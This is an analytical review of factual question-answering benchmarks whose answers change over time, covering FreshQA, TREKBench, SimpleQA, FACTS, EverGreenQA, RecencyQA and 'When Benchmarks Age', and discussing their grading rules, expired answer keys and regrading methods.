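Several papers from 2026 report FreshQA scores for newer models. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro without search on what they call the latest version of FreshQA. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning*, a DoorDash study by Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), compared five models with and without search. *Look Before You Leap*, a Chung-Ang University study by Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), graded three small open models in both strict and relaxed modes.

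*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 49 questions that have fast-changing answers and need several steps of reasoning. The table compares selected results with the 2023 scores, in percent.

| Study | Questions and release | Grading | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues | 500, April 2023 | People, Relaxed | GPT-4 | 46.4 | 77.8 |
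| Zhang and colleagues | "Latest version" | Mode not given with the score | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3 | – |
| Aboah Boateng and colleagues | 500, no release date given with the scores | GPT-4.1, Relaxed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.6 | 75.6 |
| Aboah Boateng and colleagues | Same | Same | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.6 | 75.2 |
| Ryu and colleagues | No release date given with the scores | LLM judge, Relaxed | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.0 | – |
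| Ryu and colleagues | Same | LLM judge, Strict | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | – |
| Hu and colleagues | 49, reference years 2022 to 2025 | LLM judge, main answer only | GPT-5.4 | 69.4 | 85.7 |
| Hu and colleagues | Same | Same | Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.9 | 79.6 |

These numbers don't form a single trend. Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google's own search scored slightly lower than GPT-4 did with FreshPrompt three years earlier, but the answers, graders and prompts had all changed. FreshPrompt's worked examples also showed GPT-4 how to handle the kinds of questions in FreshQA, including those with false premises.

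The release matters most when a study compares a model with and without search. If the key is old, a model can lose marks for finding the current answer, as with the question about Jeremy Lin's team in the SituatedQA experiments, and this would make search look less useful than it is. Aboah Boateng and colleagues found that the models' built-in search raised average accuracy by 16.2 points, from 56.4% to 72.6%, but without a release date readers can't tell whether an outdated key lowered the measured gain.

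*Search From the Start* names the FreshQA release it used and reports scores by question class. Its 1.4-billion-parameter search model got 42.6% on never-changing questions, 22.2% on slow-changing ones and 9.1% on fast-changing ones. Current facts can be much harder than permanent ones, even for a model trained to search.

High scores without search don't mean that models can now keep up with events unaided. Zhang and colleagues point out that FreshQA's questions stay the same and their answers often change slowly and predictably, so a strong model can answer many from memory. GPT-5.4's training data may contain many of the answers in the study by Hu and colleagues, because 33 of the 49 questions refer to 2025 and the model's cutoff is 31 August 2025. In 2023, by contrast, Vu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on facts up to a year and a half after its declared cutoff.

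The automatic judges add some noise. When Ryu and colleagues tried a text-generation method called END on Llama 3.1 8B, the model scored 13.8% in Strict mode and 13.0% in Relaxed mode. Any response that passes Strict should also pass Relaxed, so a consistent judge could not have given the higher score in Strict mode. Differences of about a point between models probably mean little.

### TREKBench: what goes wrong after a search

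The study by Hu and colleagues is mainly about why models with search still give wrong answers. Its benchmark, TREKBench-Wild, combines the 49 FreshQA questions with 95 from two harder datasets, InfoDeepSeek and SealQA. The prompt for the FreshQA questions gives a year and tells the model that words like "current" mean that year, or the end of that year if the exact time matters. It also asks for "only the final answer", so models have no room to qualify their answers.

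GPT-5.4 with search did best, answering 70.1% of the 144 questions correctly. To diagnose the failures, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the search had found the necessary information. They then gave the model only the documents that support the correct answer. If it still failed, they classed this as an interpretation failure. If it succeeded but then failed when they added the other search results, they concluded that those results had distracted it.

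Of the GPT-5.4 failures analysed, 88.9% involved a problem of interpretation or distraction and 27.8% involved a problem with the search; some involved both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. This differs from the results for RealTime QA and RT-QA, where finding the right information was the main difficulty. The evidence is limited, because the reported percentages and significance tests are consistent with samples of only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini.

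Before this analysis, Hu and colleagues set aside cases where the answer key or the judge was wrong, rather than the model. Most errors in the keys came from the passage of time. The answer had changed in 76% of them, and the supporting web page no longer contained it in another 10%. Naming a year doesn't fully prevent this. A key from spring 2025 for the latest Spiel des Jahres winner would be wrong by the end of 2025, because the jury announces a new winner every July.

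Live search results change from day to day, so Hu and colleagues built a second benchmark, TREKBench-Ctrl, with a fixed set of documents for each question. It tests how several kinds of misleading document, called distractors, affect models' answers. One example concerns the person with the most Grammy wins for Album of the Year.

- An **outdated** document was once correct. It reports that Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied with four wins, which was true until February 2024.
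- An **off-target** document answers a slightly different question. It reports that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, whereas the question isn't limited to artists.
- A **false** document is either an old one with a new date or a correct one with a name or number changed, such as a claim that John Hanes has six wins.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models, which had no access to search. Each row below the first adds distractors to the documents that support the correct answer.

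| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting documents only | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| With outdated documents | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| With outdated and off-target documents | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| With all three kinds, web addresses visible | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| With all three kinds, web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

Outdated documents alone lowered each model's score by about 6 points, far less than the full mixture did. The tests with distractors all used similar amounts of text, so length doesn't explain the difference. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks of this kind were too easy because nearly all their distractors were older than the correct documents, so a model could succeed by choosing the newest document. Even with only the supporting documents, both models missed about 30% of the questions. Some of those misses may be due to errors in the answer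 key, since Hu and colleagues kept the original answers, including those they had found to be wrong.

A further test swapped the dates of the outdated and correct documents without changing the text. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points. The models were evidently using the dates to decide which information was current, so an old document did less harm when its date was right. This supports putting dates on old answers too, at least when another program will read them, although the experiment tested dated web pages, not answers that models had dated themselves.

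## SimpleQA and EverGreenQA: removing questions whose answers change

Keeping answers current takes continual work, even for a benchmark of 600 questions like FreshQA. OpenAI avoided this work in SimpleQA by accepting only questions whose answers shouldn't change. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI's "AI trainers" wrote the questions and how later checks removed those that broke the rules. Other researchers have trained a program to find questions with changeable answers in older datasets, so that benchmark builders can delete them.

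### A season number instead of a date

Each SimpleQA question must have a single, indisputable answer that stays the same over time. "Who is Meredith's partner in Grey's Anatomy" breaks this rule because a new season could give her a different partner, so trainers had to ask about her partner "in Season 13". Wei and colleagues thought that adding "as of 2023" to questions would make the dataset somewhat contrived, so they didn't allow it, whereas OKBench requires such dates.

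The single-answer rule also keeps out many questions that depend on place. One published example is the question of which US television station the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* first appeared on. Without "US", a reader might well look for a Canadian station.

Every question also had to be answerable as of 31 December 2023. Wei and colleagues set this condition so that models with different knowledge cutoffs would be treated equally, but it works only for models whose training data reaches that date. Another example asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and a model with a cutoff of September 2021 can't have learned the answer from its training data.

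Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to find questions whose answers could change, and sent them back to the trainers. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed or the second trainer didn't think the answer would stay the same.

Finally, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and Wei and colleagues estimated from the results that about 3% of the dataset is faulty. The common faults were ambiguous questions (such as asking the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying), sources that contradict each other, and questions with two right answers. Expired answers were not among the common faults, but the check took place before the dataset's release, when few answers had had time to expire.

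### What a caveat costs

An LLM judge grades each response as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A response is correct if it contains the whole answer key and doesn't contradict it, and incorrect if it contradicts the key in any way, even tentatively. A response that neither gives the whole key nor contradicts it is graded "not attempted".

The judge's instructions illustrate the grades with a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The table also gives the grades under the revised instructions in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's 1,000-question successor to SimpleQA.

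| Response | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Malia and Sasha, but the model isn't sure and would have to check | Correct | Correct |
| Perhaps James, but this "could change over time" | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| The model needs to know which Obama the user means | Not attempted | Not attempted |

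A caveat therefore doesn't change whether SimpleQA counts an answer as correct. FreshQA's Strict mode rejects "193, as of September 2021" as the number of United Nations members, but SimpleQA's judge should accept it because it contains the key and doesn't contradict it. "As of September 2021, Lewis Hamilton" would still fail against a key of "Max Verstappen".

Conditional answers do less well. If the key is "1959", the judge might treat "1959 in the United States, 1996 in Nigeria" like the response "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" to the World Cup question, which SimpleQA counts as incorrect because only Weghorst is in the key. To stop models from gaining by listing guesses, Haas and colleagues changed the rule so that a response with several candidate answers counts as not attempted unless it settles on one. Each part of a conditional answer can be true for its own country, but the instructions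 don't distinguish such an answer from a list of guesses. The revised rule probably neither penalizes nor credits a conditional answer.

The original instructions also contain a question that SimpleQA's rules would exclude. The example for rounding is "How many citations does the Transformer Paper have?", with the key "120k". That paper, from 2017, introduced the design behind most current language models. Its citation count grows every week, so the key is soon out of date.

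### How confident a guess has to be

Wei and colleagues combine the grades into an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions that the model got right, and the share of attempted questions that it got right. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect answers and $n$ questions not attempted, this is

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

Wei and colleagues warn that under this score a model should always guess when it is more than 50% sure. The formula in fact favours guessing at much lower confidence. Let $D = 2c + 2i + n$, and suppose the model meets one more question, which it would get right with probability $p$. Its expected score is $(2c + 2p)/(D + 2)$ if it guesses and $2c/(D + 1)$ if it doesn't. Guessing is better when

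$$p > \frac{c}{D+1} \approx \frac{F}{2}$$

GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would raise its expected score. This threshold can't exceed 50% for any model. The model in the earlier example was 70% sure that the asker meant the United States, so under the F-score it should answer "1959" without asking, however well it does on other questions.

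As an alternative, Wei and colleagues suggest a penalty for wrong answers, like the one Kalai and colleagues propose. If each wrong answer subtracted as many points as a right answer adds, GPT-4o would score −22.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet −7.2, although GPT-4o has the higher F-score (38.4% to 35.0%).

Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's successor to SimpleQA, on many models. According to its page on the benchmark, it changed its prompt on 27 August 2026 to include the sentence "This is a guessing game, not a test" and to ask for a single best guess. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Across the models that Epoch AI retested, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%.

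This makes the scores a better measure of what each model has learned, since a model that tends to decline questions no longer scores below one that tends to guess when both have learned the same facts. But the scores no longer measure whether models "know what they know", as Wei and colleagues had hoped. A model that follows the prompt also can't ask for clarification or give a conditional answer.

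### The same rule in Google's FACTS benchmarks

Google adopted a similar rule in December 2025 for FACTS Parametric, a closed-book test of 2,104 questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) requires "stable facts", which are either static, like the capital of France, or tied to a date in the question, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" Capitals can change, as Zhang and Choi's example of Kazakhstan shows, so someone has to judge each question separately.

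Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflected the interests of many users and used language models to filter out those that broke the rules. They kept only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong, and three people checked each one. Even so, one of the published examples is "cristian mijares record", with the answer "59 wins, 9 losses, and 2 draws". Mijares is a boxer, and the question has no date, so the answer will be out of date if he fights again.

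FACTS Parametric uses SimpleQA's grades and adds "unknown", for cases where the judge can't tell whether the response agrees with the key. The main score is accuracy, which rewards guessing here too. OpenAI's o3 ranks above GPT-5 (57.0% vs. 55.7%), although GPT-5 was right more often on the questions it attempted (64.3% vs. 58.2%).

The rule has a stranger effect in FACTS Search, a companion benchmark that tests how well models use a search engine, because a recent change is one of the best reasons to search. Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if three people all thought its answer was not likely to change in the next five years. The benchmark makes search necessary in other ways, such as by using obscure subjects and questions with several steps. One example asks for the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years.

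### A classifier for changeable questions

SimpleQA's trainers judged by hand whether each question's answer could change over time. Pletenev and colleagues trained a classifier to do this automatically, using their own dataset, EverGreenQA. It contains 4,757 questions in seven languages, each labeled evergreen or mutable. Trained linguists assigned the labels and wrote the answers.

Many of the questions came from people testing an AI chat assistant. Most of these were mutable, so Pletenev and colleagues added 1,449 evergreen questions that GPT-4.1 wrote. They used 3,487 questions for training and 1,270 for testing. GPT-4.1 translated the questions from Russian into English and from English into the other five languages.

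On the test questions, the classifier, EG-E5, had a weighted F1 of 0.906. The best general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.875, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807. This F1 is calculated on labels rather than words, and averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size.

Part of the classifier's lead may come from learning the linguists' conventions, such as usually treating a fact as evergreen if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years. EG-E5 was trained on thousands of their labels, while GPT-4.1 was given ten examples and a short definition that described mutable answers as changing over "several years or less". On FreshQA's questions, which other people had labeled, EG-E5 scored 0.848. That figure may be slightly high, because Pletenev and colleagues had used those questions to choose among versions of the classifier.

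EG-E5 was particularly error-prone on questions with superlatives. It wrongly labelled "What is the most popular social network in the world?" evergreen and "How long did the shortest war in history last?" mutable. It also labelled "How many works has Stephen King written?" evergreen, although King is alive and still publishing. Pletenev and colleagues say a classifier needs information about whether a person is alive, because they consider every question about a dead person evergreen. But answers about dead people can still occasionally change, as when the copyright on Virginia Woolf's novel, in FreshQA's example, expired more than 80 years after her death.

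Some of the "errors" are debatable. The linguists labelled the number of living elephant species evergreen, and EG-E5 disagreed. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature began listing Africa's forest and savanna elephants separately, which raised its count from two to three. The linguists also labelled the year of Vesuvius's last eruption evergreen. The answer is currently 1944, but another eruption would change it.

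EG-E5 wrongly labelled evergreen questions as mutable about twice as often as it labelled mutable questions as evergreen. This is the safer error for a filter, because removing a good question only makes the dataset slightly smaller, while keeping a mutable one leaves an answer in the key that will go out of date.

### Six older datasets

Pletenev and colleagues then ran the classifier on six older datasets. It labelled 18% of Natural Questions mutable, close to Zhang and Choi's estimate that 16.5% of NQ-Open questions are context-dependent. They also tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the questions with and without documents that support the stored answer. The table omits the sixth dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, because the classifier labelled too few of its questions mutable for a useful comparison.

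| Dataset | Mutable questions | Evergreen, question alone | Mutable, question alone | Evergreen, with documents | Mutable, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 18% | 0.399 | 0.344 | 0.660 | 0.635 |
| MuSiQue | 17% | 0.113 | 0.080 | 0.278 | 0.315 |
| SQuAD | 12% | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| HotpotQA | 10% | 0.367 | 0.282 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA | 6% | 0.661 | 0.581 | 0.749 | 0.682 |

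Without documents, the model scored higher on evergreen questions in all five datasets, though the difference on SQuAD was negligible. Pletenev and colleagues attribute this to mutable questions often needing more recent information than the model has. This is probably part of the reason, but the answer keys are also old.

Natural Questions includes the question "who is the current minister for environment forest and climate change in india". The answer key is "Dr. Harsh Vardhan", but the correct answer in 2025 was Bhupender Yadav. A model that correctly answers "Bhupender Yadav" scores 0, the same as a model with no information about either man.

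The gap between 0.399 and 0.344 is 5.5 points. Expired keys could account for all of it if they rejected the model's correct answers on five or six of every 100 mutable questions. But expired keys also give credit for outdated answers, which hides some of the model's errors, and the scores don't show how large either effect is.

The documents narrow the gap on Natural Questions to 2.5 points, but this doesn't settle the matter, because they both give the model information it lacked and steer it towards the old answer in the key.

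An answer key can already be out of date when it is released. TriviaQA, released in 2017, gives "Princess Beatrice" as the answer to "Who is fifth in line to the throne?" Beatrice had dropped from fifth place in the British succession in 2013, when Prince George was born. Prince Harry was fifth by 2017, Prince Louis was fifth from 2018 to 2022, and Harry was fifth again in 2025. The question also doesn't say which country's throne it means.

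### Twelve speeds of change

Dividing questions into evergreen and mutable puts a share price and a national capital in the same class if both are expected to change. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) instead sorts questions into twelve classes, from "within an hour" to "never", by how soon the answer will probably change. Its dataset, RecencyQA, has 4,031 questions. Some come from FreshQA, SituatedQA and PATQA, and a language model wrote the rest.

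RecencyQA also labels 1,121 questions as non-stationary, meaning that the rate at which their answers change varies. One example is "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" The answer can change within hours during the Games but doesn't change between them. A filter applied in a year without Games could easily misclassify this question as having a stable answer.

Language models also produced the labels. Llama 3.3 70B classified each question 13 times, and the most common class became the label. Thirteen votes over 12 classes guarantee only that some class gets at least two votes, not a majority as Piryani and colleagues write. Three other models voted on whether the rate of change varies. If they voted that it doesn't, the question still counted as non-stationary when Llama's 13 answers weren't all the same. Some questions may therefore have this label because they were hard for Llama to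 classify.

Six graduate students checked the labels by judging 240 questions, with three students per question. Each question came with a short description of the circumstances. The students' majority verdict matched the dataset's class for 76% of the questions, and was the same or a neighbouring class for 81%. It matched the dataset on whether the rate varies for 78%. The labels are good enough to show broad patterns, but anyone who used them to decide which questions to delete would make many mistakes.

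Piryani and colleagues then tested six open-weight models. The best, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class for 52% of the questions when given only the question and a few worked examples. It chose the right class or a neighbouring one for 79%.

Gemma also classified the same non-stationary questions in two situations with different correct classes, such as during the Olympics and between them. It was right 46.7% of the time in one situation and 45.1% in the other, but right in both for only 14.8% of the questions. If its successes in the two situations were independent, it would have been right in both for about 21%. Gemma evidently tended to stick to one class when the situation changed. Its answers were scored against Llama's labels, so some of the failures may be due to wrong labels.

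These classes could make filtering less crude. A builder could keep a question whose answer is likely to hold for several years and give its key a review date, as FreshQA's maintainers do, instead of removing it as they would a question about a share price.

### What a filtered test leaves out

Filtering makes scores from different years comparable. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues measured GPT-4o's accuracy at 34.4%, and Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) gives 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Expired keys are unlikely to explain much of these differences. With the old "Beijing" key, a newer model could lose points for a correct answer.

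Questions whose answers don't change also have a weakness, which is that the answers have plenty of time to get into training data. Epoch AI suspects that answers from SimpleQA Verified got into the training data of Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Replacing the questions, as RealTime QA did every week, makes this less likely.

Filtering also hides whether a model adds a date to answers that might have changed, which matters to users. Two models that know the same facts would get the same SimpleQA score even if only one added dates, because SimpleQA contains almost no questions where a date would help. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed only to measure short answers to questions with one verifiable answer. The score is misleading when developers treat it as a general measure of factual reliability.

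People often ask the kinds of questions that filtering removes. In Pletenev and colleagues' study, more than half of the questions people asked the chat assistant were mutable, though those people were taking part in an internal test and may not be typical. The share was 18% in Natural Questions, which came from Google searches.

Rewriting a question to pass the filter changes what it tests. A viewer who asks about Meredith's partner probably means the latest season, or perhaps the one they are watching. If the question specifies "in Season 13", it no longer tests whether the model's response accounts for the answer changing between seasons.

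Filters for time also miss questions that depend on place. The linguists' guidelines give "Who is the president?" as an obvious example of a mutable question because political leaders change, but they don't mention that the answer also differs by country. "When was the last time states were created?" would probably pass as evergreen, since its answers, 1959 for the United States and 1996 for Nigeria, haven't changed in decades. SituatedQA's identification task avoids this problem by classifying dependence on time and place separately.

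A classifier that identifies evergreen questions can also be useful without removing the others. Pletenev and colleagues found that whether a question was evergreen was a much better predictor of whether GPT-4o would search the web than any measure of a model's uncertainty. Benchmark designers could use the same label to report results on mutable questions separately, or to check whether a model dates its answers to them. The label can also be used to select old questions for regrading with current answers. *When Benchmarks Age* does this, but it prompts the model not to count a question as time-sensitive if it depends on "personal/local context", so the states question would keep its American key.

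## Regrading five older benchmarks with current answers

Researchers can keep questions whose answers change by looking up the current answers and grading the models again. Jiang, Chang and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, did this in *When Benchmarks Age*. They compared eight models' responses to questions from five benchmarks, released between 2017 and 2023, with both the stored answers and the answers that were current in July 2025.

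The five benchmarks are TriviaQA, Natural Questions, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions, each with a passage), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and SelfAware (a test of whether models recognise questions they can't answer).

### Finding the current answers

The regrading had four steps.

1. Qwen2.5-14B, a small language model, read each question three times and decided by majority vote whether it had a checkable answer that could change over time.
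2. For each time-sensitive question, a program searched Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini extracted the answer. If Wikipedia didn't cover the subject, the program split the question into smaller ones and searched Google up to 15 times, until Qwen judged the evidence sufficient.
3. The eight models answered the same questions.
4. An LLM judge compared the answers in pairs and decided whether they stated the same fact.

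All the searches took place on 18 and 19 July 2025. Natural Questions had 798 time-sensitive questions, and finding their current answers cost $49.53, or about six cents each.

Jiang and colleagues had people check samples from each step. Qwen flagged every time-sensitive question in a sample of 150, but the reported accuracy and F1 imply that about one in six of the questions it flagged were not time-sensitive. The judge was right 97% of the time.

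The raters approved 89.52% of a sample of 105 retrieved answers, but the paper is unclear about what they checked. It describes the check once as whether an answer reflects the evidence found, and once as whether the answer is factually accurate. An answer copied faithfully from an old web page would pass the first test and fail the second. Qwen also had instructions to accept evidence that was "not the most recent", so some of the "current" answers were probably old. If an old answer matched the key, the study would not detect that the key had expired. If a retrieved answer was wrong, a correct key would look outdated.

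### Three measures, with a worked example

Let $y_i$ be the stored answer to question $i$, $y_i^*$ the current answer, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's response, and $N$ the number of time-sensitive questions. The Dataset Drift Score is the share of those questions whose stored answer is out of date:

$$\text{DDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i \neq y_i^*]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the current answer and the old key marks it wrong:

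$$\text{EMR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^* \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i]$$

The Temporal Alignment Gap is the model's score against the current answers minus its score against the old key:

$$\text{TAG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

The following ten questions are made up. The letters A, B and C stand for different answers.

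| Questions | Old key | Current answer | Response | Right by old key | Right by current answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A | A | A | Yes | Yes |
| 5–6 | A | A | C | No | No |
| 7–8 | A | B | B | No | Yes |
| 9 | A | B | A | Yes | No |
| 10 | A | B | C | No | No |

The key is out of date for questions 7 to 10, so the drift score is 4/10, or 40%. The responses to questions 7 and 8 are correct by the current answers but wrong by the old key, so the misleading rate is 20%. The model gets six questions right by the current answers and five by the old key, so the alignment gap is 10 percentage points.

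### The published scores

The table gives the main results. The last two columns are percentages of the time-sensitive questions only.

| Benchmark | Released | Questions | Time-sensitive | Drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 2.22% | 37.05% | 9.16–19.92% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 3,270 | 13.76% | 63.78% | 7.56–17.11% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 7,830 | 10.19% | 24.19% | 9.52–24.06% |
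| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 19.58% | 36.88% | 8.13–23.13% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 11.15% | 28.26% | 10.51–22.46% |

GPT-4o-mini had the highest misleading rate on every benchmark except SelfAware, where Qwen2.5-14B was slightly higher. On Natural Questions, the old key marked GPT-4o-mini's current answers wrong for 24.06% of the time-sensitive questions.

A benchmark's release date is a poor guide to how much of its answer key is out of date, although Jiang and colleagues connect drift with age. TruthfulQA has almost the same drift score as TriviaQA, which is five years older. SelfAware took many of its questions from older datasets, including TriviaQA. Its key gives China as the most populated country, although by the United Nations' estimate India had overtaken China before SelfAware came out.

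The subject of the questions matters more. In *LiveSearch*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a program to update the answers to 109 financial questions on three consecutive days in September 2026. A model that copied the previous day's answers failed 66 questions on the second day and 68 on the third. Four answers from the first day were wrong on the second and acceptable again on the third.

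The alignment gap was positive in 28 of the 40 model-benchmark pairs (70%). Jiang and colleagues conclude that today's models mostly agree better with current facts than with the old keys. All 11 negative gaps came from the four Llama models, and the remaining gap was zero. A model with a positive gap can still be out of date. On Natural Questions, seven of the eight models gave the current answer to fewer than a quarter of the time-sensitive questions.

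### Outdated answers that still earn credit

The misleading rate counts only grading errors that lower a model's score. An old key also credits outdated answers, as in question 9 of the example. *When Benchmarks Age* doesn't name the rate at which this happens, but it can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

Call this rate $W$, and let $M$ be the share of questions on which the response matches both the old key and the current answer. The score against the current answers is $M + \text{EMR}$, and the score against the old key is $M + W$. Subtracting one from the other gives $\text{TAG} = \text{EMR} - W$, so

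$$W = \text{EMR} - \text{TAG}$$

In the example, $W$ is 20% − 10% = 10%, which corresponds to question 9. The table shows the results, in percent, of applying the formula to three models' scores on the time-sensitive part of Natural Questions.

| Model | Right by current answer | Right by old key | Alignment gap | Misleading rate | Wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.97 | 23.93 | 13.04 | 24.06 | 11.02 |
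| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.68 | 22.56 | 0.12 | 11.40 | 11.28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.42 | 20.18 | −2.76 | 10.28 | 13.04 |

The old key misgraded 181 of Llama 3.1's 798 responses, marking 91 current answers wrong and 90 outdated ones right. Because these errors nearly cancel out, the model's scores under the old key and under current answers differ by only 0.12 points. Outdated answers make up half of the responses that the old key marked right for Llama 3.1, and nearly two thirds for Llama 2.

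A regrading has to remove outdated answers from the key to stop giving them credit. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) regraded 12 models after human judges had reviewed their responses, but it added the newly accepted answers to the existing key. The expanded key accepts these answers but still gives credit to outdated ones.

Newer models also give outdated answers when they can't search. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested ten models on current Australian clinical policy in July 2026. It could classify 153 of the models' 571 wrong answers, and 66% of those 153 gave an Australian rule that had since been replaced. An answer key from before the change would have marked these outdated answers right. The 66% is not a general rate, because most of the wrong answers were unclassified and the benchmark deliberately includes rules whose old or foreign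 versions are easier to find. With web search, the ten models reached 84% to 95% accuracy.

### Two drift scores that can't be right

An old key can reject a current answer or accept an outdated one only if the key differs from the current answer. The misleading rate and the wrongly credited rate therefore can't add up to more than the drift score, but for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions they add up to 35.08%, and the drift score is 24.19%.

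The judge compared each pair of answers separately, so a few contradictions are expected. It might, for example, match a rounded population figure with one answer and not the other. But the difference here is 87 questions, too many to be explained by the errors of a judge that is right 97% of the time.

The BoolQ score has a bigger problem, because it conflicts with the models' results. If 63.78% of the keys were out of date, a response could match both the key and the current answer on at most 36.22% of the questions. GPT-4o-mini matched both on 60.67%, and the other seven models also exceeded the limit.

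BoolQ's yes-or-no format makes it possible to estimate the real figure. When the key and the current answer differ, any yes-or-no response must match one of them, so each model's misleading rate and wrongly credited rate should add up to the drift score. For all eight models, the sum is between 26% and 30%. The true drift score is therefore probably about 28%, which would make BoolQ one of the least outdated of the five benchmarks rather than the most outdated by far.

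The two doubtful scores, 24.19% on Natural Questions and 63.78% on BoolQ, also appear in the paper as the percentages of time-sensitive questions that Qwen2.5-14B got right by the current answers, so they may have been copied from the wrong row. If the other figures are correct, at least 35% of the time-sensitive answer keys in Natural Questions had expired by July 2025.

### When the question comes with a passage

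For these BoolQ results, the models answered the questions without their passages. Jiang and colleagues also tested the models with the passages, as BoolQ's builders intended, and every model's alignment gap was then negative. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 4.44 to −14.89. Jiang and colleagues conclude that outdated passages lead models to answer with old facts.

This is a risk if a user wants current information, but in a reading test the passage is part of the question. If a question asks about the rules of a competition as described in a 2018 passage, the key remains correct even if the rules later change. The passage supplies the context that a question like "What city is the next winter olympics in" lacks, and a model that follows it is doing the task properly. The prompt gave no date and didn't specify whether to answer from the passage or for the present, so either answer is defensible.

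In a published exchange with reviewers of *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang and colleagues gave the example "Do you have to pay to use the ITV hub", about a British streaming service. The answer key is yes, but they found that viewers can now watch free with adverts or pay to avoid them. However, the passage describes a paid, advert-free version, ITV Hub+, as an extra, so the key looks like a misreading of the passage rather than an outdated fact. ITV also replaced the Hub with ITVX in 2022, so the question no longer has a straightforward current answer.

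### The effect on a whole benchmark

Most questions in these benchmarks are not time-sensitive, so the effect on the overall score is much smaller than the misleading rates. If 18% of Natural Questions is mutable, as Pletenev and colleagues estimate, GPT-4o-mini's misleading rate of 24.06% would lower its overall score by 0.18 × 24.06 = 4.3 points.

That calculation combines two definitions of "time-sensitive". Pletenev and colleagues ran their own classifier on a subset of 500 questions, while Jiang and colleagues prompted Qwen to examine all 7,830 and counted 10.19% as time-sensitive. With the 10.19% share, the loss is 2.5 points.

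Even this overstates how much regrading would raise the score, because regrading also takes away credit for outdated answers. The net change depends on the alignment gap. If $a$ is the original accuracy on all $|D|$ questions, the regraded accuracy is

$$a_{\text{TAG}} = a + \text{TAG} \cdot \frac{N}{|D|}$$

The table applies this to GPT-4o-mini on each benchmark, with the percentages converted to numbers of questions.

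| Benchmark | Current answers marked wrong | Outdated answers marked right | Change in overall score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 50 | 31 | +0.2 points |
| BoolQ | 77 | 57 | +0.6 points |
| Natural Questions | 192 | 88 | +1.3 points |
| TruthfulQA | 37 | 12 | +3.1 points |
| SelfAware | 61 | 20 | +1.7 points |

One reviewer of *When Benchmarks Age* multiplied each benchmark's drift score by the share of its questions that were time-sensitive. By this calculation, 0.82% of all answer keys in TriviaQA were out of date, 2.46% in Natural Questions and 8.77% in BoolQ. The reviewer wanted the paper to compare these percentages with ordinary statistical noise. Jiang and colleagues replied that the percentages were a "misleading proxy", since the errors occur only in the time-sensitive subset.

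The reviewer is right about the overall score, because the number of answers unfairly marked wrong can't exceed the number of expired entries in the key. Jiang and colleagues are also right that the old key would badly mislead someone who wants to know how a model handles changing facts. With the corrected drift scores, though, BoolQ's share falls to about 4%, and the share for Natural Questions rises to at least 3.6%.

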